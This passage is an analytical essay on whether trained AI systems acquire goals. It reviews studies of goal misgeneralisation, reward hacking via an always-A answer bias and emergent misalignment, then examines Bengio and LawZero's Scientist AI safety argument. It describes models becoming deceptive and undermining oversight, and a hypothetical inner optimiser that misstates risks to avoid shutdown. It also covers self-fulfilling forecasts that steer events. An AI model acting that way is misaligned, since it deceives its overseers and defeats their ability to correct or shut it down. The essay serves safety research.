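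The model, latent policy gradients, fits reasonably well. Its error on Brown and Young's measure is 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every result is equally likely. A version that uses only the last stage of training scores 0.204, so an agent's history matters. A version given both goals but not their order scores 0.153, almost as good as the full model. Perhaps the most impressive test used only agents with one stage of training to estimate $S$ and $\tau$, then predicted the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

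### What the maze agents were not asked to do

This is good evidence that systems trained by reward can keep pursuing goals in situations where they were never rewarded for it. But the new situations were similar to the training ones. The agents had already spent millions of steps learning to reach objects in mazes of the same size and kind, and only the objects changed. Even so, the typical agent scored most objects below reaching nothing, although agents with more varied training pursued more of them.

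Consistent scores don't require planning either. A network with a strong tendency to move towards crosses and a weak tendency to move towards red things would produce them without searching or predicting the effects of its moves. Only about a fifth of the squares were walls, so heading towards an object and stepping around the occasional wall might account for most of an agent's success. Brown and Young didn't change the rules of movement or put the object behind a locked door, which might have distinguished a planner from an agent with good habits. Their mazes also contained nothing worth acquiring for later use and no threat to switch the agent off, so the experiment couldn't reveal instrumental subgoals.

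Some of the choices may have been accidents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) checked for this in a similar maze by making one of the objects invisible. The agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the other object, so the researchers counted an 80% preference as a complete one. Accidents like these would add noise to Brown and Young's scores, though they seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, with one type of network.

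Every agent in the study learned from reward, starting from random weights. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a system trained only to predict would become an agent, and its results may not apply to a language model, which is pre-trained before it receives any reward.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a language model can already do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared success on the first attempt with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. After the usual supervised training on example answers, reinforcement learning raised the first figure but lowered the second. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but its attempts became less varied. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning widened the range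 of problems the model could solve. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, when the reward depends only on the final outcome, large improvements on the original model can in the worst case require exponentially many rewarded attempts. If reinforcement learning affects goals as it affects solutions, which nobody has established, it would more often make an existing tendency common than create a new one.

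In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, for instrumental subgoals, such as keeping itself running, at 16 points in its training. The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, where a program can check the result. At each of the 16 points, the model responded to the same 76 scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed such a subgoal.

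| Point in training | Responses with an instrumental subgoal | Share of the 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall. The fall is fairly convincing, since it continues over several checkpoints and a larger model from the same family also ended lower (22.4%, down from 35.5% after training on example answers). There is much weaker evidence for a rise during reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, and the peak is six responses above the level at that point. At the peak checkpoint, a second judge agreed with GPT-4o only 55% of the time.

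They also checked whether the wording of the scenarios could explain the pattern. Harmful wording and other aspects of framing accounted for only about 15% of the variation in scores. A further check statistically adjusted the scores for harmful wording, and the average at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. The match is so exact that the procedure may not have been able to change the averages at all. Another possible problem is the limit of 1,024 tokens per response. If reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning longer, more responses from later checkpoints may have been cut off before they reached a plan.

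Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that the model became less goal-directed. The scenarios measure what the model writes about subgoals, and a model could write less about staying switched on while becoming more persistent at maths. A more direct test would be to compare the same checkpoints on tasks that separate effort from ability, such as the block-tower tasks of Everitt and colleagues.

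### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded ten models for choosing the right answer, which was always option A. Control versions of the models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. The test used 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

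After the biased training, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and its accuracy was 31%, compared with 26% and 82% for the control. Some models could still do the maths. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5 3B reached the right answer in its reasoning and then selected a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The larger Qwen models mostly continued to choose the right answer, even though the reward was the same.

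The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues then gave the model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The model chose the harmful act in 84% of attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B.

Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and it fits the loose definition that Shah and colleagues use. But a model that always picks A would do so whatever the question and whatever followed, so it doesn't need to steer towards an outcome, whereas the CoinRun agent had to get past enemies to reach the end of the level. The result is evidence that reward can give a language model a lasting habit, but only weak evidence that reward can give it a goal.

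### How narrow training spreads

Training a model on insecure code can change its behavior more broadly, making it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of such questions after training on 6,000 examples, while the original model gave none. Versions trained on secure code, or on agreeing to harmful requests, didn't change in the same way.

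That training used examples, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in some runs and for right answers in others, in coding and in health, legal and car-maintenance advice. In many of these areas, rewarding wrong answers made the model malicious outside that area, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, they suspect that training activated a character the model had already learned. They also found that in a setting closer to ordinary development, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, though it did become more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight.

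*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues found it in base models, and Wang and colleagues found it in models that had never had safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a modest correlation (about 0.3) between how badly a model behaved on a question after narrow training and how badly the pre-trained model had done on it.

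Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a model to give risky financial advice without making it behave worse elsewhere. They tried different learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better on other tasks. In most cases, the better a model learned its narrow task, the further the bad behaviour spread.

Betley and colleagues describe this behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that recommends robbing a bank in one conversation and praises dictators in the next has acquired an unpleasant character, but it isn't pursuing a goal.

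### Undoing what training did

Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the malicious behavior caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that an even faster recovery depended largely on a difference in answer length. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, forty safe examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could misbehave again.

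Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more steps of training with the options shuffled. Some went back to choosing answers normally. But two of the three runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the non-maths questions, which neither stage of training had included. Developers who tested a retrained model only on maths could therefore miss that it still favoured A in other subjects.

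## Training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

The models that kept choosing option A had learned the habit from a reward, and further training only partly removed it. The Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a highly capable system whose training gives it no goal. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to build it. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument that its central component, a predictor, is very unlikely to turn out dangerous.

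The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets a probability of 0.05. A language model instead gives probabilities for the next word. If most of the pages it learned from claimed that the Earth was flat, it would tend to continue "The Earth is" with "flat". It would also learn to write like people with goals, because people wrote the pages.

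### Recording who said what

Before training, developers would convert every text into two kinds of record, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun goes round the Earth, which is false, although it is true that he wrote it. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become the true statement that somebody said hello. The predictor has to treat whether a source was right as a separate unknown and estimate it from all the records together.

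Suppose a resident writes on a town's message board, "The culvert under Mill Lane is blocked." The record states that on 3 March a resident of Mill Lane wrote this on the message board. The unknown is whether the culvert was blocked on 3 March. Suppose 5% of the town's culverts are blocked at any time. A resident posts such a message with probability 0.4 if the culvert is blocked and 0.02 if it is clear, perhaps because they want the council to come and sweep the road. By Bayes' rule,

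$$P(\text{blocked} \mid \text{post}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.51$$

The data also include a factual record that a gauge below the culvert measured normal flow that morning. If a normal reading has probability 0.1 when the culvert is blocked and 0.9 when it is clear, the probability of a blockage falls to about 0.10. A hundred people might then repost the message without looking at the culvert. They would have reposted it whether or not the resident was right, so the probability stays at 0.10. A model trained to continue text, however, would become more likely to write that the culvert is blocked.

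The council can now ask how likely the high street is to flood tonight. If the chance is 0.30 with a blocked culvert and 0.02 with a clear one, the answer is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.05.

In general, developers train the predictor $Q$ so that its answer about a statement $y$, given some context $x$, approximates

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records. $P_0$ is the prior, a broad distribution over possible causal explanations of the world, which might favour explanations with short descriptions. $P_n$ is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating the prior on the records. No computer could calculate it exactly for every statement in English, so a neural network has to approximate it.

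The network gets no direct information about whether the culvert was blocked. It learns this indirectly, because training requires it to account for whether each claim was true when explaining why somebody made it. With the figures above, it assigns a post about a culvert a probability of 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.04. If it wrongly treated half of all culverts as blocked, that probability would be 0.21. Residents post much less often than that, so training would lower its estimate of how many culverts are blocked.

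A component called the Explainer proposes other unknowns that might matter, such as whether the resident wanted the road swept, and the predictor gives each one a probability. The system can average its answer over several explanations and show them to the user. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral. It can propose misleading explanations, as long as the predictor assigns their probabilities impartially.

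Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the type of model and the data, not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If every record about the culvert were mistaken, it would repeat the mistake.

### What the training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant when no signal in it depends on the effects that the predictor's released answers have on the world. This applies to the training score, to the rule for adjusting the weights and to the choice of which version to keep. It rules out several common practices:

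- Developers can't reward the predictor because the street stayed dry or because the council liked its answers.
- They can't release several saved versions (checkpoints), see whose forecasts come true and keep the best one. A version might have done well by influencing events.
- They can't feed the predictor's own released answers, or what followed from them, back into the same training run.
- They can't reward it for effects that it merely expects. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a conference talk, gave the example of rewarding lower prediction errors in the future. That could favour forecasts that persuade engineers to provide more computing power.

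The predictor can still learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. It can answer "How likely is the street to flood if the council opens the gate?" as it would any other question. Developers can also record what happens after deployment and add those records to the data used to train a new predictor later.

That last permission could leave a gap. Suppose a company trains ten predictors, sells access to all of them, and bases its next model on the design whose forecasts came true most often. Every training run follows the rules, but the company is selecting for forecasts that come true, even when they come true by influencing people. Bengio and colleagues' argument covers a single run, so developers would need a similar rule for choosing between designs.

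Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Imagine rearranging the possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely, while leaving the past alone. Let $\sigma$ be such a rearrangement, let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor $Q$ with its questions about the future rearranged to match, and let $T(Q \to R)$ be the probability that a training step turns $Q$ into another predictor $R$. The training is consequence-invariant when every such rearrangement leaves these probabilities the same:

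$$T(Q \to R) = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma R)$$

If developers rewarded one future over another that was equally likely beforehand, swapping the two would change what training did, and the equation would fail. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior $P_n$ has the matching symmetry. They admit that the condition on training is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that how exactly it relates to the list of forbidden practices needs more work.

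### Forecasts that make themselves true

LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in a World Cup match and also has to predict the result. The player can make the prediction accurate by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

A predictor that only publishes numbers can have similar influence. Suppose it forecasts the probability that a town's petrol station will run out of fuel tomorrow. If the published forecast is below 0.30, people ignore it and the station runs out with probability 0.05. If the forecast is 0.30 or higher, people rush to fill their tanks and the station runs out with probability 0.98.

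| Published forecast | Do people rush to buy fuel? | Actual chance of running out | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.250 |
| 0.98 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.020 |

Both 0.05 and 0.98 are correct once published, but 0.98 has the smaller error because the result is more certain when everyone rushes to the pumps. Training that rewarded published forecasts for accuracy would therefore favour the forecast that causes a shortage.

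The Scientist AI's developers would instead ask, "If the published answer were $q$, how likely would the station be to run out?", for many values of $q$. The correct reply is 0.05 for every $q$ below 0.30 and 0.98 for the rest. The predictor doesn't choose $q$, so it can't lower its error by choosing one that causes a shortage. The scaffold then looks for an answer that would still be right after publication:

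$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{answer} = q))$$

The "do" means that the system publishes $q$ regardless of the reasons for publishing it. This matters because past warnings of a shortage probably came when fuel was already low. A predictor that relied only on how often shortages followed warnings would overestimate the effect of a warning, just as the delivery predictor attributed to route A the effect of the quiet mornings on which drivers had used it.

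In the petrol example, the scaffold finds two consistent answers, 0.05 and 0.98, and has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit, audited criteria, such as picking the answer with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits to the least about the future. Either way, the choice still affects the world, but people can read the code that makes it.

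Sometimes no forecast matches the chance that results from publishing it. Suppose the council opens a sluice gate whenever the forecast chance of a flood is at least 0.30. The chance is 0.05 with the gate open and 0.50 with it shut, so any forecast of 0.30 or more is too high and any lower forecast is too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish whichever forecast comes closest to the resulting chance. To two decimal places, that is 0.29, which leaves the gate shut and is off by 0.21. A forecast of 0.30 would be off by 0.25, but it would open the gate and make a flood ten times less likely. To choose 0.30, the scaffold would need a criterion about floods as well as one about accuracy.

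All of this depends on good answers to the "if the answer were $q$" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. The town publishes only one forecast a day, so nobody sees what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues propose creating toy situations in which forecasts affect events, then adding the results to the training data. It isn't clear how well lessons from toy situations would carry over to a real rush for petrol.

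Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what their symmetry condition adds. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor can be accurate and still steer the number. For example, it could forecast a 0.75 chance of moving up whenever the number is below 10 and a 0.25 chance whenever it is above 10. The number would then drift to 10 and stay nearby.

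A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. The prior treats mirror-image futures as equally likely, so the forecast for an upward move from −5 must equal the forecast for a downward move from 5. The steering predictor gives 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

But steering towards 0 passes the test because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the questions people ask. They haven't analysed that number. The dependence on symmetries could be a serious limit in practice, because a wet street and a dry street aren't mirror images, and it is hard to say which rearrangements of the future would protect the council.

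### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The developers define "dangerous" in terms of a harmful event they choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set threshold, compared with never letting it answer questions. For instance, a threshold of 0.1 would allow the odds to rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000.

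Bengio and colleagues then group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. They prove that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before training, when the networks' weights are random, some fraction of the networks in each band is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most $10^{-9}$. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were $10^{12}$ instead, the bound would be 1, which would not limit the chance at all.

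The proof is short. At any step, the predictor is in some band. Given its band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the fraction of predictors in that band that were dangerous before training, and that fraction is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$.

The theorem needs a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$, and it needs training never to reach predictors that random initialisation couldn't have produced. The safety case needs much more:

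- $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to be tiny. This is plausible only for harms that require many coordinated errors, so the argument doesn't cover disasters that one honest mistake could cause.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to be fairly small. Consequence-invariant training is the main reason to expect this, because nothing in the training score points towards the dangerous predictors.
- The prior and the data have to be neutral. If somebody had picked the records so that honest answers would lead to harm, the predictor could be accurate and harmful at once.
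- The exact posterior, used behind the same guardrail, has to stay below the threshold. Many answers that are acceptable one by one could still add up to an unacceptable risk.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice, partly because a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Nobody can therefore collect a sample of random networks that predict as accurately as a trained one and count how many are dangerous.

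A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it is eventually safe if the posterior is. This result does not cover predictors that are still short of that point in training, which includes every predictor that anyone will use.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The argument for a tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that a system would have to make many errors that fit together to do great harm. In the talk, Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, a player who moves at random for 100 turns has a probability of $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$, of making a good enough move every turn.

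The 2026 paper's example is a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 dangerous replies to each of them to get through, which is 10,000 wrong judgements in all. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

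That exponent depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that they all come from a single flaw, such as treating any warm and reassuring message as harmless, and that 1% of predictors have it. Those predictors would misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the rest would misjudge none. The probability of making all 10,000 errors would then be 1%, the same as the probability of making any one of them.

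| Cause of the errors | Fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A separate accident for each error | $10^{-20{,}000}$ |
| 100 independent flaws, each causing 100 errors | $10^{-200}$ |
| One flaw that causes every error | 0.01 |

A neural network's errors often have a common cause. For example, training a language model on insecure code changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The last row is an extreme case, but it seems closer than the first row to how networks fail.

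Bengio and colleagues call the 1% figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ is defined as the actual fraction that make the whole pattern of errors. This definition makes the theorem correct whatever causes the errors, but it also means that the figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ isn't evidence about the size of $R_{\text{shell}}$.

Their other caveat concerns "flat directions", changes to a predictor that barely affect its training loss. A formula in their appendix shows how much these matter. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions, of which 10,000 bear on the harm. If the predictors in a band are equally likely to err in every direction, those 10,000 questions account for 1% of a predictor's squared error on average. The chance that they account for 2% or more is less than $10^{-849}$.

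Now suppose an error on a harm-related question adds only a hundredth as much to the training loss as the same error elsewhere. Predictors with equal loss would then have, on average, about half of their squared error on those questions. Many would still be harmless, because some of the errors would make them too cautious. But large errors on those questions would be normal, and the tiny probability would no longer apply.

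The paper's remedy is to reserve a guaranteed share of the training for safety questions, so that errors on them are heavily penalized. This should help with harms that developers have thought of, but they must cover every question whose answer could change the chance of the harmful event, which is hard for a gradual harm such as psychological harm.

Go also shows why the other factor, $C_{\text{bad}}$, matters. A random network has practically no chance of playing well, but AlphaGo played well after learning only to predict human moves, before it was rewarded for winning. People play to win, so it learned good moves by predicting theirs. Contextualisation is meant to break this kind of link by treating human behaviour as something to explain instead of copy. But if harmful coordination were linked to accurate prediction in some other way, training could make it common without anyone rewarding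 it.

### Could the predictor still acquire a goal?

An inner optimiser is a search process that arises inside a network and has a different goal from the one the developers trained the network for. Suppose the predictor contained one whose goal was to stay in use. It might answer most questions accurately, because inaccurate predictors get replaced, but underestimate a risk only when the true figure would lead people to switch it off.

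Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimiser would still need to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm. Training penalises those errors, and predictors that make them should be rare among predictors with the same loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers.

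This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an inner optimiser is a shared cause that makes coordinated errors easy. Once a network contains a goal and a search, it can make all 10,000 errors without further coincidence, and without much memory, since the same goal is in the weights every time somebody asks a question. The likelihood of coordinated errors therefore depends on how often training produces such a network, and we can't work that out by counting the possible patterns of answers.

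The training method gives a better reason for optimism. The predictor's answers in training do not affect which record comes next, so on Butlin's account it cannot learn to act for the sake of later results, whereas the CoinRun agent could. The experiments with reward-trained agents are therefore weak evidence that a predictor would acquire a goal.

Another objection is that accurate prediction is itself a goal. A system with the goal of low error might try to make the world more predictable, as in the petrol example, or get more computers. Bengio and colleagues answer that the training data are fixed. Nothing the predictor does to the world can change its score on records developers have already collected, so training gives it no incentive to do anything except answer.

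This seems right about the incentives, though a reward doesn't determine what a system learns. A network could conceivably learn accuracy as an aim and pursue it by other means after deployment. But it would never have practised those means in training, let alone succeeded with them, so this route to a goal looks less likely than an inner optimiser that arises because searching helps with prediction.

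### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answers

A network may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Suppose it can detect from rainfall and flow records that a culvert is blocked, but it has learned to answer with whatever an inspector would report. Inspectors are usually right, so the difference might never show up in training. If an inspector missed a blockage, the predictor would give the wrong answer even though it had the information to give the right one. Researchers call the problem of getting at such information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

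The separate record types help here because a user can ask either whether the culvert is blocked or whether the inspector will say it is, and training should teach the network to treat these as different questions. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words, and training tests whether those reasons are consistent with one another. But Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might never put some of what it learns into words, so they claim only a partial solution.

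In the talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. Suppose the predictor classifies every statement as true, false or unknown. With enough data and computation, it should become confident only about what the evidence establishes. It might still answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but people can then refuse to go ahead.

Because future harm is rarely certain either way, Bengio would ask whether its probability, given all the data, falls within a range such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer even when "Will there be harm?" doesn't.

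The 2026 paper proves that confident mistakes become rare as training continues. For example, the share of questions on which the predictor gives a probability above 0.95 while the true posterior is below 0.90 shrinks towards zero. However, the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask after deployment. Anyone who doubts that the network will learn the right thing will doubt that assumption too.

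When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meaning of statements could drift inside the network. For example, "the culvert is clear" could come to mean that an inspector would call it clear. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions to prevent this, because a wrong meaning would fit some of them badly. That is plausible for culverts, where anyone can measure the flow, but less convincing for statements about intentions or emotional harm, which people mostly know about through what others say.

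### Can it be accurate, and can anyone build it?

Critics of the 2025 proposal on AI safety forums argued, among other things, that a predictor that ignored its own influence would describe a world without itself, and would be wrong whenever people used its answers. The 2026 design mostly deals with this by having the predictor work out what would follow from each possible answer, provided that it can learn to do this.

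Critics also objected that nobody can discover causes by passively reading data, and that science requires experiments. This is partly right, but the predictor would have records of many other people's experiments, and it could use the fact that causes come before effects. The scaffold could also search databases and run simulations, then add the results to the predictor's input. But if developers trained the predictor on how useful its own requests turned out to be, the conditions of the safety argument would no longer hold.

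Suppose nobody has done the experiment that would decide between two theories. Under one, a drug has a 0.9 chance of working, under the other it has a 0.1 chance, and the evidence supports both equally. The predictor would answer 0.5 and not seek more evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues intend this, since a system with no drive to resolve its uncertainty has no reason to interfere with the world. But it is a real drawback, because an agent that could run a trial would soon know which theory was right.

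The doubts about feasibility are harder to answer. Ordinary language is ambiguous, the posterior cannot be calculated exactly, and the answers depend on the choice of prior where data are scarce. Bengio and colleagues would handle ambiguity and approximation errors by widening safety margins and having the system decline to answer when it is too unsure. These measures should make the system safer, but if it often declined to answer, it would have trouble competing with one that didn't.

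Contextualisation is another practical problem, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to achieve but don't supply an algorithm. Somebody has to decide which records count as facts, and the published examples are not entirely consistent. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, whereas the 2026 paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. In the talk, Bengio also classed claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The stricter rule is safer, since the predictor treats every record marked as fact as true, but it leaves few factual records outside mathematics, computing and measurement. The predictor would then have to learn what "true" means for history or politics almost entirely from indirect evidence.

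### What LawZero has built and tested

Most of the case for the Scientist AI still rests on informal argument. The bound and the symmetry of the posterior are proved, but the claims that $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small are not. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

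LawZero doesn't appear to have published any results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page concerns ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it was, and the models could often identify it perfectly. Developers sometimes use the blanking method during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to safety testing in general, but it doesn't test contextualisation, consequence-invariant training or the bound.

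In September 2026, LawZero secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for research staff and computing, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026.

Researchers could test some of the assumptions before building the final predictor. Bengio and colleagues want that predictor to start from random weights, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. But they suggest training such a model further on contextualised data and checking whether it becomes more honest and accurate. Researchers could also give a predictor pairs of questions such as "Is the culvert blocked?" and "Did the inspector say that the culvert is blocked?", and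 check whether it distinguishes between them in subjects where it has seen few factual records.

Testing the bound is harder. Researchers could train many predictors, group them into narrow bands of loss and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny, but finding none would do little to support it, because a few thousand predictors are too few to distinguish a dangerous fraction of one in a million from one of $10^{-200}$.

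## Which safety guarantees hold when an agent uses a non-agent

Suppose LawZero builds its predictor, the safety argument turns out to be right, and the predictor has no goal. The council connects it to the sluice-gate program, which picks the gate setting with the lowest chance of a flood. Someone who wanted to flood the town could copy that program and change "lowest" to "highest". The predictor would get the same questions and return the same unbiased probabilities.

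A system can therefore be dangerous even if its most capable component has no goals. A flood also wouldn't show that the predictor was trying to cause one, because the cause could be a malicious program, a score that left something out, a broken motor or an accidental error in the forecast.

### Tracing harm to a component

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that interactions between models, memory, tools and user interfaces can obscure the root cause of a failure. The cause is easier to find if investigators can change one component at a time. Suppose the council's program floods the next village. The investigators could rerun that night's decisions with the same predictor but a score that counts flooding in the village. If the program now chooses a harmless setting, the original score was at fault. They could also keep the original score and replace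 the predictor.

The program's log would help too. If the predictor gave the village a 0.6 chance of flooding and the program opened the gate anyway, the predictor worked as intended. If it gave 0.01, the forecast may have been wrong, but events that unlikely sometimes happen, and one wrong forecast is very weak evidence of a hidden goal. A long series of errors that all favoured the same outcome would be stronger evidence, though biased records could also cause them.

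Testing a model by itself can miss risks that appear only in the whole system. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) found that models with unchanged weights complied with harmful requests much more often in some cases, and less often in others, when they ran inside a scaffold for scientific work. Miehling and colleagues argue more generally that a system can have more agency than any of its parts, so researchers who study only the models will underestimate the risks.

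### What the predictor's guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues say their argument covers only harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden aims. It doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, agents that developers build around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. In a May 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio described it as a guarantee that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord".

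Interaction is the least obvious of these exclusions. Suppose two towns share a river, with a village between them, and each town has its own predictor and gate program. Opening either gate alone raises the village's chance of flooding from 0.01 to 0.015, which both towns consider acceptable, but opening both raises it to 0.30. Each predictor assigns a low probability to the other town's gate opening, because that gate has nearly always stayed shut, so during a big storm both programs open their gates.

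Neither predictor has a goal, and each made a reasonable forecast from its own records. A single predictor serving both towns could have given the right figure if somebody had asked about the two gates together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that interacting agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying each one separately.

### Who can find a harmful goal, and who can change it

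A harmful goal can belong to a user, the scaffold or the component, and different people can deal with it in each case.

| Where the goal is | Who can detect it | Who can change it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's mind | The company that provides access, or the police | Only the user, though the company can cut off access | Access limits, monitoring and law |
| In the scaffold | Anyone who can read the code or sees the results | Whoever runs the scaffold | A better score, or a guardrail |
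| In the component's weights | Perhaps only the developer, using special tests | Whoever can retrain or replace the component | Different training, or an independent model as a check |

Suppose a speculator who wants to buy flooded land cheaply asks a predictor how likely the village is to flood if the upper gate opens at high water. A council engineer might ask the same question, and the honest answer would be the same. The company that runs the predictor could notice a suspicious pattern of questions and close the speculator's account. Retraining the predictor to be more honest wouldn't help, because its answers were already correct.

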